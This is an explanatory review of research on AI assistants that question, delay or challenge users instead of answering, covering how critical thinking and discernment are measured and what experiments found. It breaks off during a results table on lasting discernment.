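# AI tools that prompt people to evaluate information: do they improve critical thinking, and whom do they help most?

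## What critical thinking is and how an improvement can be measured

Evaluation-prompting assistants are AI tools that lead users to assess a claim or argument rather than only supplying an answer. Some ask questions about the evidence. Others withhold their verdict until the user has given one, object to the user's reasoning, or teach a procedure for checking claims. Answer-giving assistants, the more familiar kind of chatbot, state a verdict or recommendation with or without an explanation. Designers of evaluation-prompting tools hope to make people better at judging information, and researchers have tested whether the tools do this mainly in experiments from 2025 and 2026.

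*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a chatbot trial in the United States, India and Singapore. The test material included a photograph of a parade, with a caption claiming that over 200,000 Amish people registered to vote for Donald Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. The photograph shows an Amish parade in Ohio in 2020. Suppose a reader learns this from a chatbot and correctly rates the claim false. The correct rating alone does not show that the reader's critical thinking has improved.

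A reader who compared a photograph's date and place with its caption would give the same rating as one who copied the chatbot's conclusion, so the rating alone cannot show whether a reader thought critically. To tell the two readers apart, an experimenter has to decide beforehand what counts as thinking well, and then see how each reader judges without the chatbot.

### Skill and disposition

Much research still starts from a definition of critical thinking that a panel of 46 experts worked out in 1988 and 1989. About half were philosophers, and the rest came from education and the social and physical sciences. Facione, who reported the results in *Critical Thinking* (1990), ran the panel for the American Philosophical Association using the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions, read one another's anonymised arguments, and revise their views. The panel defined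 critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" that results in interpretation, analysis, evaluation and inference, and in an explanation of the considerations behind the judgement. More simply, it is deliberate judgement about what to believe or do, made by interpreting, analysing and evaluating evidence and arguments.

The panel named six core skills: interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation and self-regulation. In the Amish case, interpretation means identifying the claim in the caption. Analysis means noticing that the photograph serves as evidence for a number, and evaluation means deciding whether a picture of a parade could support any number. Self-regulation means applying the same skills to one's own reasoning, for example by asking whether the claim seems plausible only because it suits one's political preference.

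As well as skills, the panel listed dispositions, which are habits of mind such as inquisitiveness, open-mindedness and diligence in looking for relevant information. Of the experts, 61 per cent counted the dispositions as part of what "critical thinking" means. Another 30 per cent wanted to keep the term for the skills alone, and argued that a sophist who reasons expertly to deceive is still a critical thinker, though not a good one. A larger majority of the panel, 83 per cent, accepted that the dispositions describe *good* critical thinkers.

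The distinction between skill and disposition matters for testing. A person may be able to judge whether a piece of information is true and still not do so, as the American assessment organisation NCIEA (2021) points out. The review *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found only a moderate correlation between skills and dispositions. Most experiments on misinformation explicitly ask participants how accurate a claim is. This gives them a reason to evaluate the claim that they may not have at home, so these experiments measure the skill much more directly than the disposition. Researchers can also mistake greater use of a skill for an improvement in it. Subtle prompts that draw attention to accuracy can improve people's judgements of news, according to earlier studies cited in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation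 but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025). Such prompts teach no method of checking, so if they help, it is most likely because people start using a skill they already had.

The panel cautioned that although the skills apply across fields, using them well in a particular field often "demands domain-specific knowledge", as Facione records. Someone who can spot a recycled photograph may not know how to judge a claim about a drug trial. A gain on one kind of material is therefore weak evidence of a gain on another.

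### Three outcomes that can come apart

Experimenters can measure improvement in three ways. *Assisted performance* is how well people judge while the AI is available. *Unaided performance* is how well the same people judge without it. A test straight afterwards measures what is still fresh in people's minds, so a delayed test on new claims is a better measure of learning. *Transfer* is improvement on claims that the AI never discussed with the user. Jaidka and colleagues similarly distinguish "object-level learning", a corrected belief about one claim, from "metalearning", a checking procedure that the user can apply to another claim without help.

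Performance with an AI assistant can be a misleading measure of a person's own skill. Suppose a person judges 60 of 100 headlines correctly alone, and an assistant judges 90 correctly. If the person accepts every verdict, their score rises to 90, but it falls back to 60 without the assistant. The 30-point gain is real and perhaps useful, but the person's own judgment has not improved. The person also repeats all ten of the assistant's errors. Researchers call following the AI when it is wrong over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right under-reliance. A test can show whether users are judging the assistant's advice only if the assistant is sometimes wrong.

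A good score straight after the conversation is better evidence, but it can have several causes. If the test repeats the claims the assistant discussed, participants can do well by remembering the verdicts. If the claims are new, participants may just be briefly more suspicious than usual. A correct verdict can also leave other beliefs unchanged. Rani and colleagues describe the "continued influence effect", in which people keep drawing inferences from a false story even after a well-designed correction.

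The delayed test on new claims is harder because the reader has to remember the procedure, notice that a new claim calls for it, and make the effort to apply it without being prompted. Our reader may remember for years that the Amish photograph came from Ohio and still never look up the origin of another picture. Long use of an assistant could even reduce unaided performance if people get used to leaving the checking to it. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens, but a gain in assisted performance does not show whether later unaided performance will rise or fall.

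Every stage needs a comparison group, because people may do better on a second test simply because they have practised or because its claims happen to be easier. The relevant figure is the difference between the change in people who used the assistant and the change in similar people, chosen at random, who did not.

### Discernment and how to score it

Measuring an improvement requires a score for how well a person judges information. The usual one is *discernment*, which measures how well a person tells true claims from false ones, separately from any general tendency to believe or doubt. Counting only the false claims a person rejects would give a perfect score to someone who rejects everything.

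Jaidka and colleagues asked participants for two ratings of each claim on a scale from 1 to 5, one for how truthful it seemed (T) and one for how fake it seemed (F). They then combined the two so that a higher number always means a more accurate judgement:

- for a false claim, score = ½ × [(6 − T) + F]
- for a true claim, score = ½ × [T + (6 − F)]

Subtracting a rating from 6 reverses the scale, so 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4. A participant who gives the false Amish claim a truthful rating of 2 and a fake rating of 4 scores ½ × (4 + 4) = 4. The same ratings for a true claim give ½ × (2 + 2) = 2. A participant's overall score is the average across claims.

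That average depends heavily on the mix of true and false claims. For example, an imaginary doubter rates every claim 2 for truthful and 4 for fake. An imaginary careful reader is unsure about false claims (3 for truthful, 4 for fake) and fairly confident about true ones (4 for truthful, 2 for fake).

| | Doubter | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| Score on each false claim | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Score on each true claim | 2.0 | 4.0 |
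| Average, five false claims and one true | 3.67 | 3.58 |
| Average, three false claims and three true | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| Truthful rating of true claims minus that of false claims | 0 | 1 |

The doubter gets the higher score on the mostly false set without telling any true claims from false ones. On the balanced set, the doubter's score drops to 3.00, the same as a person would get by choosing the middle of every scale. A reader who believed everything would similarly gain from a mostly true set. So a rise in the average shows better discernment only if the set is balanced or the researchers also report results for true and false claims separately. This matters for the trial that used the formula, because Jaidka and colleagues describe all six of their items as fake news in one passage and as either true or false in another, which leaves the mix unclear.

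The measure in the bottom row of the table avoids the problem by giving true and false claims equal weight, however many there are of each. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) uses this measure, the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims, with a believability scale from 1 to 7. Participants who read the full briefing gave false claims an average of 2.80, against 3.03 among those who read none. True claims averaged about 5.08 in both groups. The gap was therefore roughly 0.23 points wider among those who read the briefing, entirely because they believed false claims less. The experiment also used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and so does the doubter's approach of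 rating every claim the same.

Experiments suggest that counting only the false items people reject can overstate how well they tell true from false. In *FakeNewsLab* (Ruffo, 2021), 7,298 volunteers marked 20 news items as true or false, and they identified the false items correctly more often than the true ones. A test with only false items would have overstated their accuracy. In *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021), a randomised experiment in Pakistan, some respondents tended to label both fake and true news as fake. A study that counted only rejected falsehoods would have recorded this as a success, although these respondents had become more sceptical without getting better at telling fake news from true.

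### Tests, questionnaires and behaviour

A discernment task is one kind of objective test, in which each answer is either right or wrong. Standardised reasoning tests are another. In the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, for example, people draw conclusions, evaluate arguments and recognise unstated assumptions. Critics doubt that items in formal logic capture the untidy reasoning of real situations. A more basic limitation is that a lucky guess and a sound argument earn the same mark on most discernment tasks. In the full version of the Delphi report, Facione argues that assessment should target the quality of the thinking behind an answer, and not only whether the answer is correct. One member of the Delphi panel warned that self-regulation in particular is very hard to assess on paper.

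Questionnaires that ask people about their own habits and abilities are cheap and give some information about dispositions. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) presents one for AI users, developed over six studies with 1,341 participants. Respondents rate 13 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Five concern verification ("I try to check whether AI content is reliable"), four concern the motivation to understand how AI works, and four concern reflection on its ethical and social effects. Scores are fairly stable, with a correlation of .70 between two sittings a week apart. They are also unrelated to a measure of the wish to make a good impression (.01), which eases the concern that people answer to look good.

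High scores are modestly associated with good judgement. In the last of the six studies, 191 adults judged 12 statements in a chatbot interface, half of them true and half false. Some statements came with a link to a relevant page; others had an irrelevant link, a broken one or none. Each additional point on the five-point scale went with about 7 percentage points more accuracy, or less than one extra statement in twelve. Questionnaire scores accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy between people. High scorers did better mainly where the chatbot offered no usable evidence, and Lau and colleagues infer that they looked for it elsewhere. But participants could answer "unsure", which was scored as an error, so high scorers may have done better partly because they were more willing to commit to an answer. The study is also correlational, so it cannot show that raising someone's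 score would raise their accuracy.

Questionnaires are weakest when they are used to measure change. Zahra and colleagues followed 14 undergraduates through a semester of statistics in which ChatGPT served as a "thinking partner". The students were to think a problem through alone, discuss it with the AI, and then report how their thinking had changed. Their average self-rating for using AI tools rose from 1.36 to 2.86 on a three-point scale, and they reported gains in most areas of AI literacy. Their scores on the Watson-Glaser test did not change reliably: the average percentile went from 44 to 37 for drawing conclusions, stayed at 36 for evaluating arguments, and went from 33 to 37 for recognising assumptions. With 14 students and no comparison group, the test could easily have missed a moderate gain, so the pilot does not prove that the method failed. It does show that a questionnaire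 and a test can give very different results for the same course.

A third kind of evidence comes from recording behaviour, such as whether people open a source, how long they spend on a claim, what they ask, and what they do with the reply. In the same pilot, the chat logs were less encouraging than the questionnaires. Students most often pasted in a finished answer and asked whether it was right, and only 51 of their 442 messages counted as higher-order thinking.

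Changing an AI's suggestion does not necessarily show that a student has thought harder than one who accepts it unchanged. In *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, Lee and Yu (2026) studied 44 students at two American universities. A chatbot asked each student to accept or adapt its suggestions for a course project and to write down why. On a scale for evaluating information, which covers relevance, credibility and logical strength, the students who adapted scored 1.61 on average and those who accepted scored 1.44. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = .649), but the groups may still differ, since samples this small reliably reveal only large differences. The written reasons are stronger evidence. Some students accepted a suggestion because they had compared it with their needs and found it adequate, while others kept most of the content and altered it to suit a particular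 audience. Lee and Yu conclude that critical use depends on the reasoning behind a decision, which the decision alone does not show.

None of these measures is sufficient alone. The most direct evidence that a tool improves judgement is how well people can tell true claims from false ones when the claims are new and the tool is unavailable. Questionnaires and logs can help explain such a result, but they are poor substitutes for it.

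### Characteristics of the user

The same assistant may help one person and do nothing for another. Four characteristics of the user come up repeatedly as possible reasons, and they are easy to confuse because each sounds like being "a good thinker".

*Need for cognition* is a stable tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. The standard questionnaire has 18 items, such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". It measures this tendency rather than ability, so a person can score high and still get hard problems wrong.

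*Cognitive reflection* is the tendency and ability to hold back an intuitive answer and work out a better one. Psychologists measure it with short trick questions. For example, a farmer had 15 sheep and all but 8 died; how many are left? The intuitive answer is 7, but the correct answer is 8. In a study by Lau and colleagues, 84 per cent of participants answered this correctly, but only 35 per cent correctly answered another question by recognising that a hole three feet deep, long and wide contains no dirt. Unlike need for cognition, cognitive reflection is measured by performance, but scores also reflect general intelligence and skill with numbers, and many participants in online studies have seen the questions before.

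*Prior knowledge* is what a person already knows about the topic of a claim, so it can vary widely from one headline to the next. A factual quiz can measure it. *Media literacy* is knowledge of how media messages are produced and skill in judging their credibility. Researchers measure it with questions about how news and advertising work, with practical tasks, or by asking people to rate their own skill, which they may misjudge.

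The Amish photograph shows the differences between the four fairly well. Prior knowledge, such as a rough idea of how many Amish adults live in Pennsylvania, would help a reader judge the claim. A media-literate reader knows that a genuine picture can carry a false caption, and looks for where the picture first appeared. Cognitive reflection helps a reader resist the impression that a photograph of a rally proves something about voter registration, and need for cognition makes a reader more likely to find the exercise worth the effort.

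These characteristics overlap, but less than one might expect. Lau and colleagues found that scores for critical thinking in AI use correlated .36 with need for cognition but did not reliably predict cognitive reflection; if anything, the relation was slightly negative. They attribute this partly to flaws in the trick questions used to measure cognitive reflection. Another possible reason is that people who report checking things carefully don't always catch their own first mistake. Either way, a study that measures one of these characteristics has not measured the others.

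## Assistants that question, delay or object instead of answering

The usual argument for making an assistant question, delay or object is that people examine a claim only when they have some doubt about it. Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, report a version that draws on John Dewey's theory of reflective thinking, in which reflection starts from perplexity and a person has to suspend judgement while investigating. A polished AI answer may remove the perplexity before the person investigates.

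### Seven designs applied to one claim

Suppose a post on a town's forum says, "We got white streetlights last year and burglaries fell by 20 per cent. White light keeps burglars away." The figure is correct, but burglaries also fell by 19 per cent in the neighbouring towns, which kept their yellow lamps, so the new lights probably did very little. If a reader asks an AI assistant about the post, an assistant that gives answers will reply that the claim is misleading and mention the other towns. An assistant could handle the request in at least seven other ways.

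*Cognitive forcing* makes the reader think before accepting the AI's advice. The assistant asks the reader to rate the claim first, or withholds its verdict for thirty seconds. It then shows the verdict and lets the reader change the rating. This is meant to give the reader an independent judgement to compare with the verdict. Designers borrowed the method from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty conclusions.

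An assistant can also *turn its explanation into a question*. After finding the flaw in the post, it asks, "If burglaries fell almost as much in towns with the old lamps, does the fall show that white light works?" The reader gets the same information as from an explanation but has to draw the inference.

In a *Socratic dialogue*, the assistant guides the reader's evaluation with a series of questions, each based on the last answer. It might begin by asking what would have happened to burglaries without the new lights. The reader says they would have stayed the same. The assistant asks how anyone could check that, and the reader suggests looking at other towns. They turn to the figures only after this exchange. The dialogue should make the reader state an unspoken assumption and notice that nothing supports it.

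A fourth design gives *evidence for and against each option*. In this example, the assistant lists the timing of the fall and the possibility that burglars avoid well-lit streets as reasons to think the lights caused it, and the neighbouring towns as a reason to think something else did. It gives no verdict, so the reader has to weigh the two sides.

A *devil's advocate* argues against whatever the reader thinks. If the reader believes the post, it points out that burglaries also fell elsewhere. If the reader dismisses the post, it objects that a similar fall across the whole town could hide a real improvement on the darkest streets. The aim is to get readers to look for weaknesses in a position they have already taken, which people seldom do unprompted.

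With *feedback on the user's own reasons*, the reader explains why they believe a claim before the assistant responds. For example, if the reader writes, "I believe it because the police published the figures," the assistant replies that police figures are good evidence that burglaries fell, but no evidence of why. This gives the reader practice in what the Delphi panel called self-regulation, because the reasoning being examined is their own.

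Finally, a tool can place *marks and questions on a text* while someone reads it. It might highlight "White light keeps burglars away" and display "What else changed that year?" beside it. The browser extension Iffy-Or-Not (2026) works this way. The marks are meant to make the reader notice that a sentence needs checking. Unlike all the other designs, which need a reader curious enough to consult an assistant, they can also reach someone who was about to scroll past.

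### Who chooses the line of inquiry

When the assistant asks about the neighbouring towns, it has already done the hardest part of the evaluation, which was to think of comparing them, and the reader only has to answer. The AI also chooses what to examine when it plays devil's advocate or marks a text. In a Socratic dialogue, the reader's answers influence the next question, but the AI still directs the conversation. An assistant that lists evidence for and against collects the material, but the reader decides which item to pursue. Feedback on reasons starts from whatever the reader thought relevant, and an assistant that requires a first rating leaves the reader to decide what to examine.

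Questions chosen by the AI can help someone who doesn't know where to start, but the reader then depends on the AI to find the right problem. If it asks whether the police figures are reliable, the reader may spend all their effort on the one part of the post that is correct. A reader who chooses the questions may never think of the neighbouring towns, but they practise a step they will have to take alone when no assistant is available.

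Tankelevitch and colleagues instead rank designs by how directly they challenge the user. The most direct use questions and criticism, while less direct ones structure the user's own work or present information in a new form. All are meant to help the user reason forward to a conclusion instead of backward from a finished answer. With a delayed verdict, the user reasons forward only until the verdict appears and may then simply adopt it.

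### Questions compared with explanations and advice

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of AI explanations turned into questions. The 204 participants judged whether the conclusions of socially divisive statements followed from the reasons given. The experiment compared giving them no feedback, a causal explanation of the AI's assessment, or the relevant information framed as a question. Participants detected logically flawed statements significantly better with questions than with explanations or no feedback.

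One plausible reason is that people often take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and don't check further, a problem Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe in their review of earlier research. A question gives the user no conclusion to accept.

However, the AI in the experiment was always correct. A question can reveal what the assistant thinks: "Does the fall show that white light works?" rather suggests that it does not. A participant who merely followed such hints would have scored well without reasoning, and the experiment included no mistaken hints that could have exposed this. Participants also had the tool in front of them while they judged, so the result concerns assisted performance. And because the gain was in spotting flawed statements, a general rise in suspicion could have contributed to it. On the project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use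 Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the researchers add that questions increased people's desire to verify information with additional sources. That is encouraging, although wanting to check a source is easier than checking it. (The page gives the number of participants as 210.)

Questions seem to work better when the user also gets something to reason with. In *Thinking Assistants* (2023), Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni asked 80 people whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years. One group wrote their thoughts in an empty text box. The other three groups each talked to a chatbot that only asked questions, only gave advice, or did both. Two raters who did not know each person's group counted the reasons and decision strategies in each text or conversation.

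After excluding two people, Park and colleagues found significantly more reasoning in the group that received both questions and advice than in any of the other three (p < .001). Several users of the questions-only chatbot found its questions hard to answer and complained that they "weren't really going anywhere". In the streetlight case, "What would convince you?" is likewise a frustrating question for someone who doesn't know that crime often rises and falls across a whole region. Once the assistant mentions the neighbouring towns, the reader can check whether crime changed there too.

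The experiment cannot show that anyone judged better, because it measured how many reasons came up, and a question about one's own priorities has no correct answer. The chatbot's own suggestions may also have inflated the count, since raters counted strategies that came up in the conversation. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because the advice-only chatbot offered plenty of strategies and its users still scored lower. The four groups gave similar ratings of how deeply they had thought.

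### Forcing people to review an AI's plan

In January 2026, Ghosh and colleagues published a larger comparison that included mistakes by the AI. The 214 online participants, mostly in the United Kingdom, reviewed AI output for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising council meeting minutes. For each task, the AI presented a plan listing its proposed steps and a draft that followed the plan. The researchers planted one error in each of three plans: a wrong step in one, a missing step in another, and irrelevant steps in the third. The other two plans were sound.

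Participants first rated how ready the output was for use. They then answered a prompt, rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. The prompt depended on their group:

- The *assumptions* prompt asked them to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed in proposing it.
- The *what-if* prompt asked them to pick the most critical step and explain what would happen if it failed or changed.
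- A third group answered both prompts, in that order.
- The control group only clicked a button to proceed.

Feedback counted as accurate if it identified the planted error or, for a sound plan, found none. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the comparisons behind this conclusion show only that it did better than the what-if prompt, without adjusting for participants' traits. People who answered the assumptions prompt accepted flawed output less often than people who answered the what-if prompt (p = .008 after correction for multiple comparisons), and their feedback was more accurate (p = .04). They did not differ significantly from the control group on either measure, so it remains unclear whether either prompt did better than a button.

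The assumptions group changed their readiness ratings more often than the control group (p = .03), but this difference was no longer reliable after the researchers accounted for differences between individuals and tasks. Changing a rating also doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

A second analysis makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers estimated accuracy with a statistical model that adjusts for the task and for participants' traits. The order of the groups came out exactly reversed:

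| Prompt | Participants | Rank for accuracy, unadjusted | Accuracy estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 1st | 33% |
| Both | 59 | 2nd | 42% |
| None | 60 | 3rd | 52% |
| What-if | 50 | 4th | 58% |

Taken literally, the model implies that the assumptions prompt made people considerably worse at reviewing the output. Ghosh and colleagues do not explain why this reverses the order of the groups in the unadjusted figures, and even describe the two orders as consistent. The results for the tasks also reverse, with people less accurate on tasks with errors in the unadjusted figures but more accurate on them in the model. The most likely explanation is that inaccurate answers were mistakenly coded as successes in the model. If so, all its results change direction, and people given the assumptions prompt did better than the control group. The reported significance tests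 do not settle the matter, because they give both p = .002 and p = .33 for the comparison between these two groups, and a correction for multiple comparisons would not normally produce so large a gap.

Another reason for caution is that the assumptions group was the smallest. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, so the groups should have started out almost equal in size, and they attribute the differences to people dropping out. If less patient participants left the assumptions group, those who stayed may have already been more careful. But the prompt may not have made them leave, because 59 people remained in the group that had to answer both prompts.

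The experiment also measured need for cognition, with a six-item questionnaire. In the model, people with higher scores were slightly more accurate, but the association could be due to chance (p = .07), and its direction is uncertain, as are the model's other results. There was no reliable evidence that the effect of the prompts depended on participants' traits, either for accuracy (p = .27) or for changes of rating (p = .08). However, this interaction test pooled several traits, and each group had only 45 to 60 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of need for cognition. The groups also differed somewhat in need for cognition before they began (p = .05).

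### Criticism of the AI, the group and the user

Some assistants raise objections as well as asking questions. In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Sarkar (2024) of Microsoft Research argues for "AI as provocateur", a system that points out weak arguments, hidden assumptions and other perspectives instead of completing the user's report. Sarkar finds encouragement in a 1980s education study in which a computer periodically asked students questions such as "what kind of image have I created from the text?" The students' reading comprehension showed a lasting improvement. Professionals under time pressure may respond differently.

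Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested the idea in a tool for drawing up shortlists. The user loads a table, such as a list of job applicants, and the AI suggests criteria for ranking the rows. The tool displays a "provocation" of at most two sentences beside each criterion, criticising the AI's suggestion. If the AI proposed ranking applicants by years of continuous employment, a provocation might warn that this penalises people who took time off to care for a child.

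Drosos and colleagues studied 24 participants, only some of whom saw provocations, and concluded that provocations can induce critical thinking, including thinking about one's own thinking. People's experience of provocations depended on how urgent and important the task was, their expertise, whether they could act on the criticism, and how responsible they felt for the outcome. The study mainly examined this experience. It is useful for designing such a tool, but it does not estimate how much better the resulting shortlists are.

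Researchers have mostly studied devil's advocates in groups, which often settle on an early favourite. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. All members of a group saw four facts about each candidate, and each member privately saw two more. Each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew. In two of the three conditions, an AI summarised what people had said, encouraged quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too quickly. The AI did not know the facts about the candidates, so it could not steer anyone to the right answer.

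Of the 46 groups without the AI, 15 chose the best candidate (32.6 per cent). With the AI, 26 of 46 did so (56.5 per cent), whether it wrote to members privately or to the whole group. This is stronger evidence than Danry and colleagues' that an assistant can improve a judgement without supplying the conclusion. But the AI combined three kinds of help, so it is unclear how much the devil's advocate contributed. Part of the gain may also have come from a dissenting member joining a majority that was already right. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously.

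*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) studied groups with an AI devil's advocate and found mixed reactions among people in the minority. One participant in a junior role felt less isolated: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another saw little effect on the decision and thought it better to save the energy. The researchers hypothesize that moderate criticism improves decisions and makes groups willing to keep using the tool, while too much overloads people and sours the discussion.

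An assistant can also criticize the user's own reasoning. Microsoft's *The Future of AI in Knowledge Work* describes a comparison of two assistants for a complex investment task. RecommendAI gave recommendations, while ExtendAI encouraged users to set out their reasoning first and then gave feedback on it. Both had benefits, and RecommendAI's concrete suggestions often inspired users to explore new directions. Recommendations have an advantage here, since feedback on a user's reasoning may never bring up an option the user had not considered.

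### Learning modes in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

The largest AI companies have added questioning modes to their chatbots, mainly for students. ChatGPT's *Study Mode* guides a learner step by step with questions and hints instead of showing the full answer, and Gemini's *Guided Learning* explains concepts gradually and checks understanding with short prompts, according to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025). Anthropic calls Claude's version *Learning Mode*.

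Google and OpenAI both took the approach further in 2026. In August, TechRadar's *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers' homework is exactly how AI should behave* described a ChatGPT for Teens feature meant to recognise when a student wants it to do an assignment and steer them towards working it out. In November, Phillips (2026) announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* that Google was bringing Guided Learning to its search engine and Google Classroom. Google presents this as a way to foster critical thinking.

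Modes meant to withhold answers may still give them. For *TeachLM* (2025), researchers developing their own educational model informally tested all three companies' modes in dozens of conversations. They found that the modes often gave away answers, relied on multiple-choice questions and responded poorly to confusion. The tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies have since released much stronger models, so the current modes may behave better.

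Google and the organisation Fab AI report a controlled trial of Gemini's Guided Learning mode in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The trial enrolled 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms were assigned to use Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, and the others continued with standard instruction. Mathematics results in the Guided Learning classrooms improved by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the comparison classrooms (p = .029), enough to move an average student ahead of about 60 per cent of the comparison group. The estimate includes students who never used the tool, although 69 per cent did. The main analysis covered 1,423 students, according to the review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026).

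This is a substantial result for mathematics, but it doesn't show that students became better at judging information. It also doesn't show that questions work better than answers, because no classroom used an ordinary chatbot. The gain could have come from the guided questions, clear explanations, or the novelty of working with an AI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a comparable trial of its own mode.

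### Distrust and irritation

All these designs add friction by making users do more before they reach a conclusion. The main objection is that friction may leave people more suspicious or more annoyed without improving their judgement.

"What else changed that year?" is a good question to ask about the streetlight post, but it applies to any before-and-after comparison. A reader who learns to ask it without learning what would count as a good answer may become too suspicious, and dismiss a careful study of street lighting as readily as a forum post. An assistant that questions only doubtful claims partly avoids this problem, if it can tell which claims are doubtful.

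The best available evidence on whether the prompts caused general distrust comes from the two sound plans in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues. If they had, people who answered the prompts should have rejected these plans more often. Instead, the control group wrongly rejected them most often and the assumptions group least often, though none of the differences was significant. The results show no sign of general distrust, but two tasks are weak evidence for ruling it out, especially as one was a warm-up with a 45-word notice.

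There is stronger evidence that these assistants irritate people. Sarkar, who advocates critical AI, concedes that "a constant barrage of criticism would frustrate users". In a 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing, the versions that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones participants liked least. Of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed separately, one called the assumptions prompt "more annoying than helpful", and another said the what-if prompt interrupted their thinking. Users' habits also matter. Park and colleagues released an assistant that asks prospective researchers questions to help them think about their interests, and collected 223 conversations. Most users at first expected direct answers, and those who kept expecting them engaged about half as much as those who adapted.

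Yet people do not always mind being questioned. In the plan experiment, participants with prompts reported about the same overall mental workload as those without. Seven of the 12 interviewees called the version without a prompt the least useful, and none thought it supported critical thinking best. Their reaction seems to depend largely on whether the question is specific enough to help. The assumptions prompt gave people a particular step to examine, and some interviewees said it showed them where to begin with a long document.

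How people feel about a tool is a poor guide to whether it works. Participants in the plan experiment rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, but combining them did not reduce over-reliance any further. Irritation matters more for whether people keep using a tool. Participants in an experiment answer the prompts because the researchers pay them to, while a user at home can switch to a chatbot that simply answers. Two interviewees preferred to have no prompts in their everyday AI tools, explaining that they were already critical of what AI produces. The interviews do not show whether they were right.

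## Whether better judgement lasts when the assistant is gone

People who think the moon landings were staged often point out that the American flag seems to wave in the photographs, although the moon has no wind. An AI can explain that a horizontal rod along the top edge held the flag out. This may correct one belief, but knowing about the rod won't help people judge a doubtful claim about a vaccine or an election. For that they need a habit such as looking for an ordinary explanation before accepting an extraordinary one. Researchers have good evidence that a conversation with an AI can correct a belief for months, but much less evidence that it can teach such a habit.

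### Corrections that last for months

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Each participant described the theory, explained why they found it convincing, and rated their confidence in a summary of it from 0 to 100. The AI then argued against the theory with evidence that addressed those reasons, and the participant rated the summary again. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

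Costello and colleagues also found that participants believed less in conspiracy theories they had not discussed. This may be because they applied what they had learned to other theories, or simply because losing an argument about one made them more doubtful of all conspiracy theories, including the few that are true.

In a later paper, *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversations at a time to find out which ones mattered. In the first experiment, with 1,290 American adults and GPT-4, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on the 100-point scale. When the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The effect did not detectably change when the AI was told to inform rather than persuade, when its replies were half as long, or when participants expected a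 debate. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so some of these features may still have smaller effects.

A single written message produced most of the effect of a conversation. In the second experiment, 903 people either talked to GPT-5.2 about their theory, read one message it wrote for them, or chatted with it about something unrelated. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79 per cent of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58 per cent to all of it.

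The corrections therefore depend mostly on evidence that the AI finds. An AI model that sorted the factual claims in the first experiment's messages classed 47 per cent of them as specific facts, such as the rod in the flag. Only 3 per cent concerned what counts as evidence, such as "motive is not evidence and capability alone is not evidence", which a reader could apply to almost any conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues were trying to change beliefs rather than teach such principles, and their chatbot taught few of them. The fact that a correction lasts is therefore little reason to expect that people also gained a lasting skill in judging evidence.

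### Accuracy before, with and after the AI

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani and colleagues tested whether people got better at judging news without the assistant. They adapted the conspiracy chatbot to news pictures with captions, some real and some AI-generated. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and could search the web, tried to change the minds of participants who had misjudged an item and confirmed the judgement of those who were right.

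The analysis covers 67 adults in the United States and Britain who took part in three sessions, at the start of the study and after two and four weeks. Each session had three stages:

1. Participants judged four items alone, two real and two fake.
2. They discussed the same four items with the chatbot and judged them again.
3. They judged four new items alone.

This produced three results, which answer different questions:

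| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the AI, compared with just before it | +21.3 points on average |
| New items straight after the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points (p < .001) |
| Items before the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (p = .127) |

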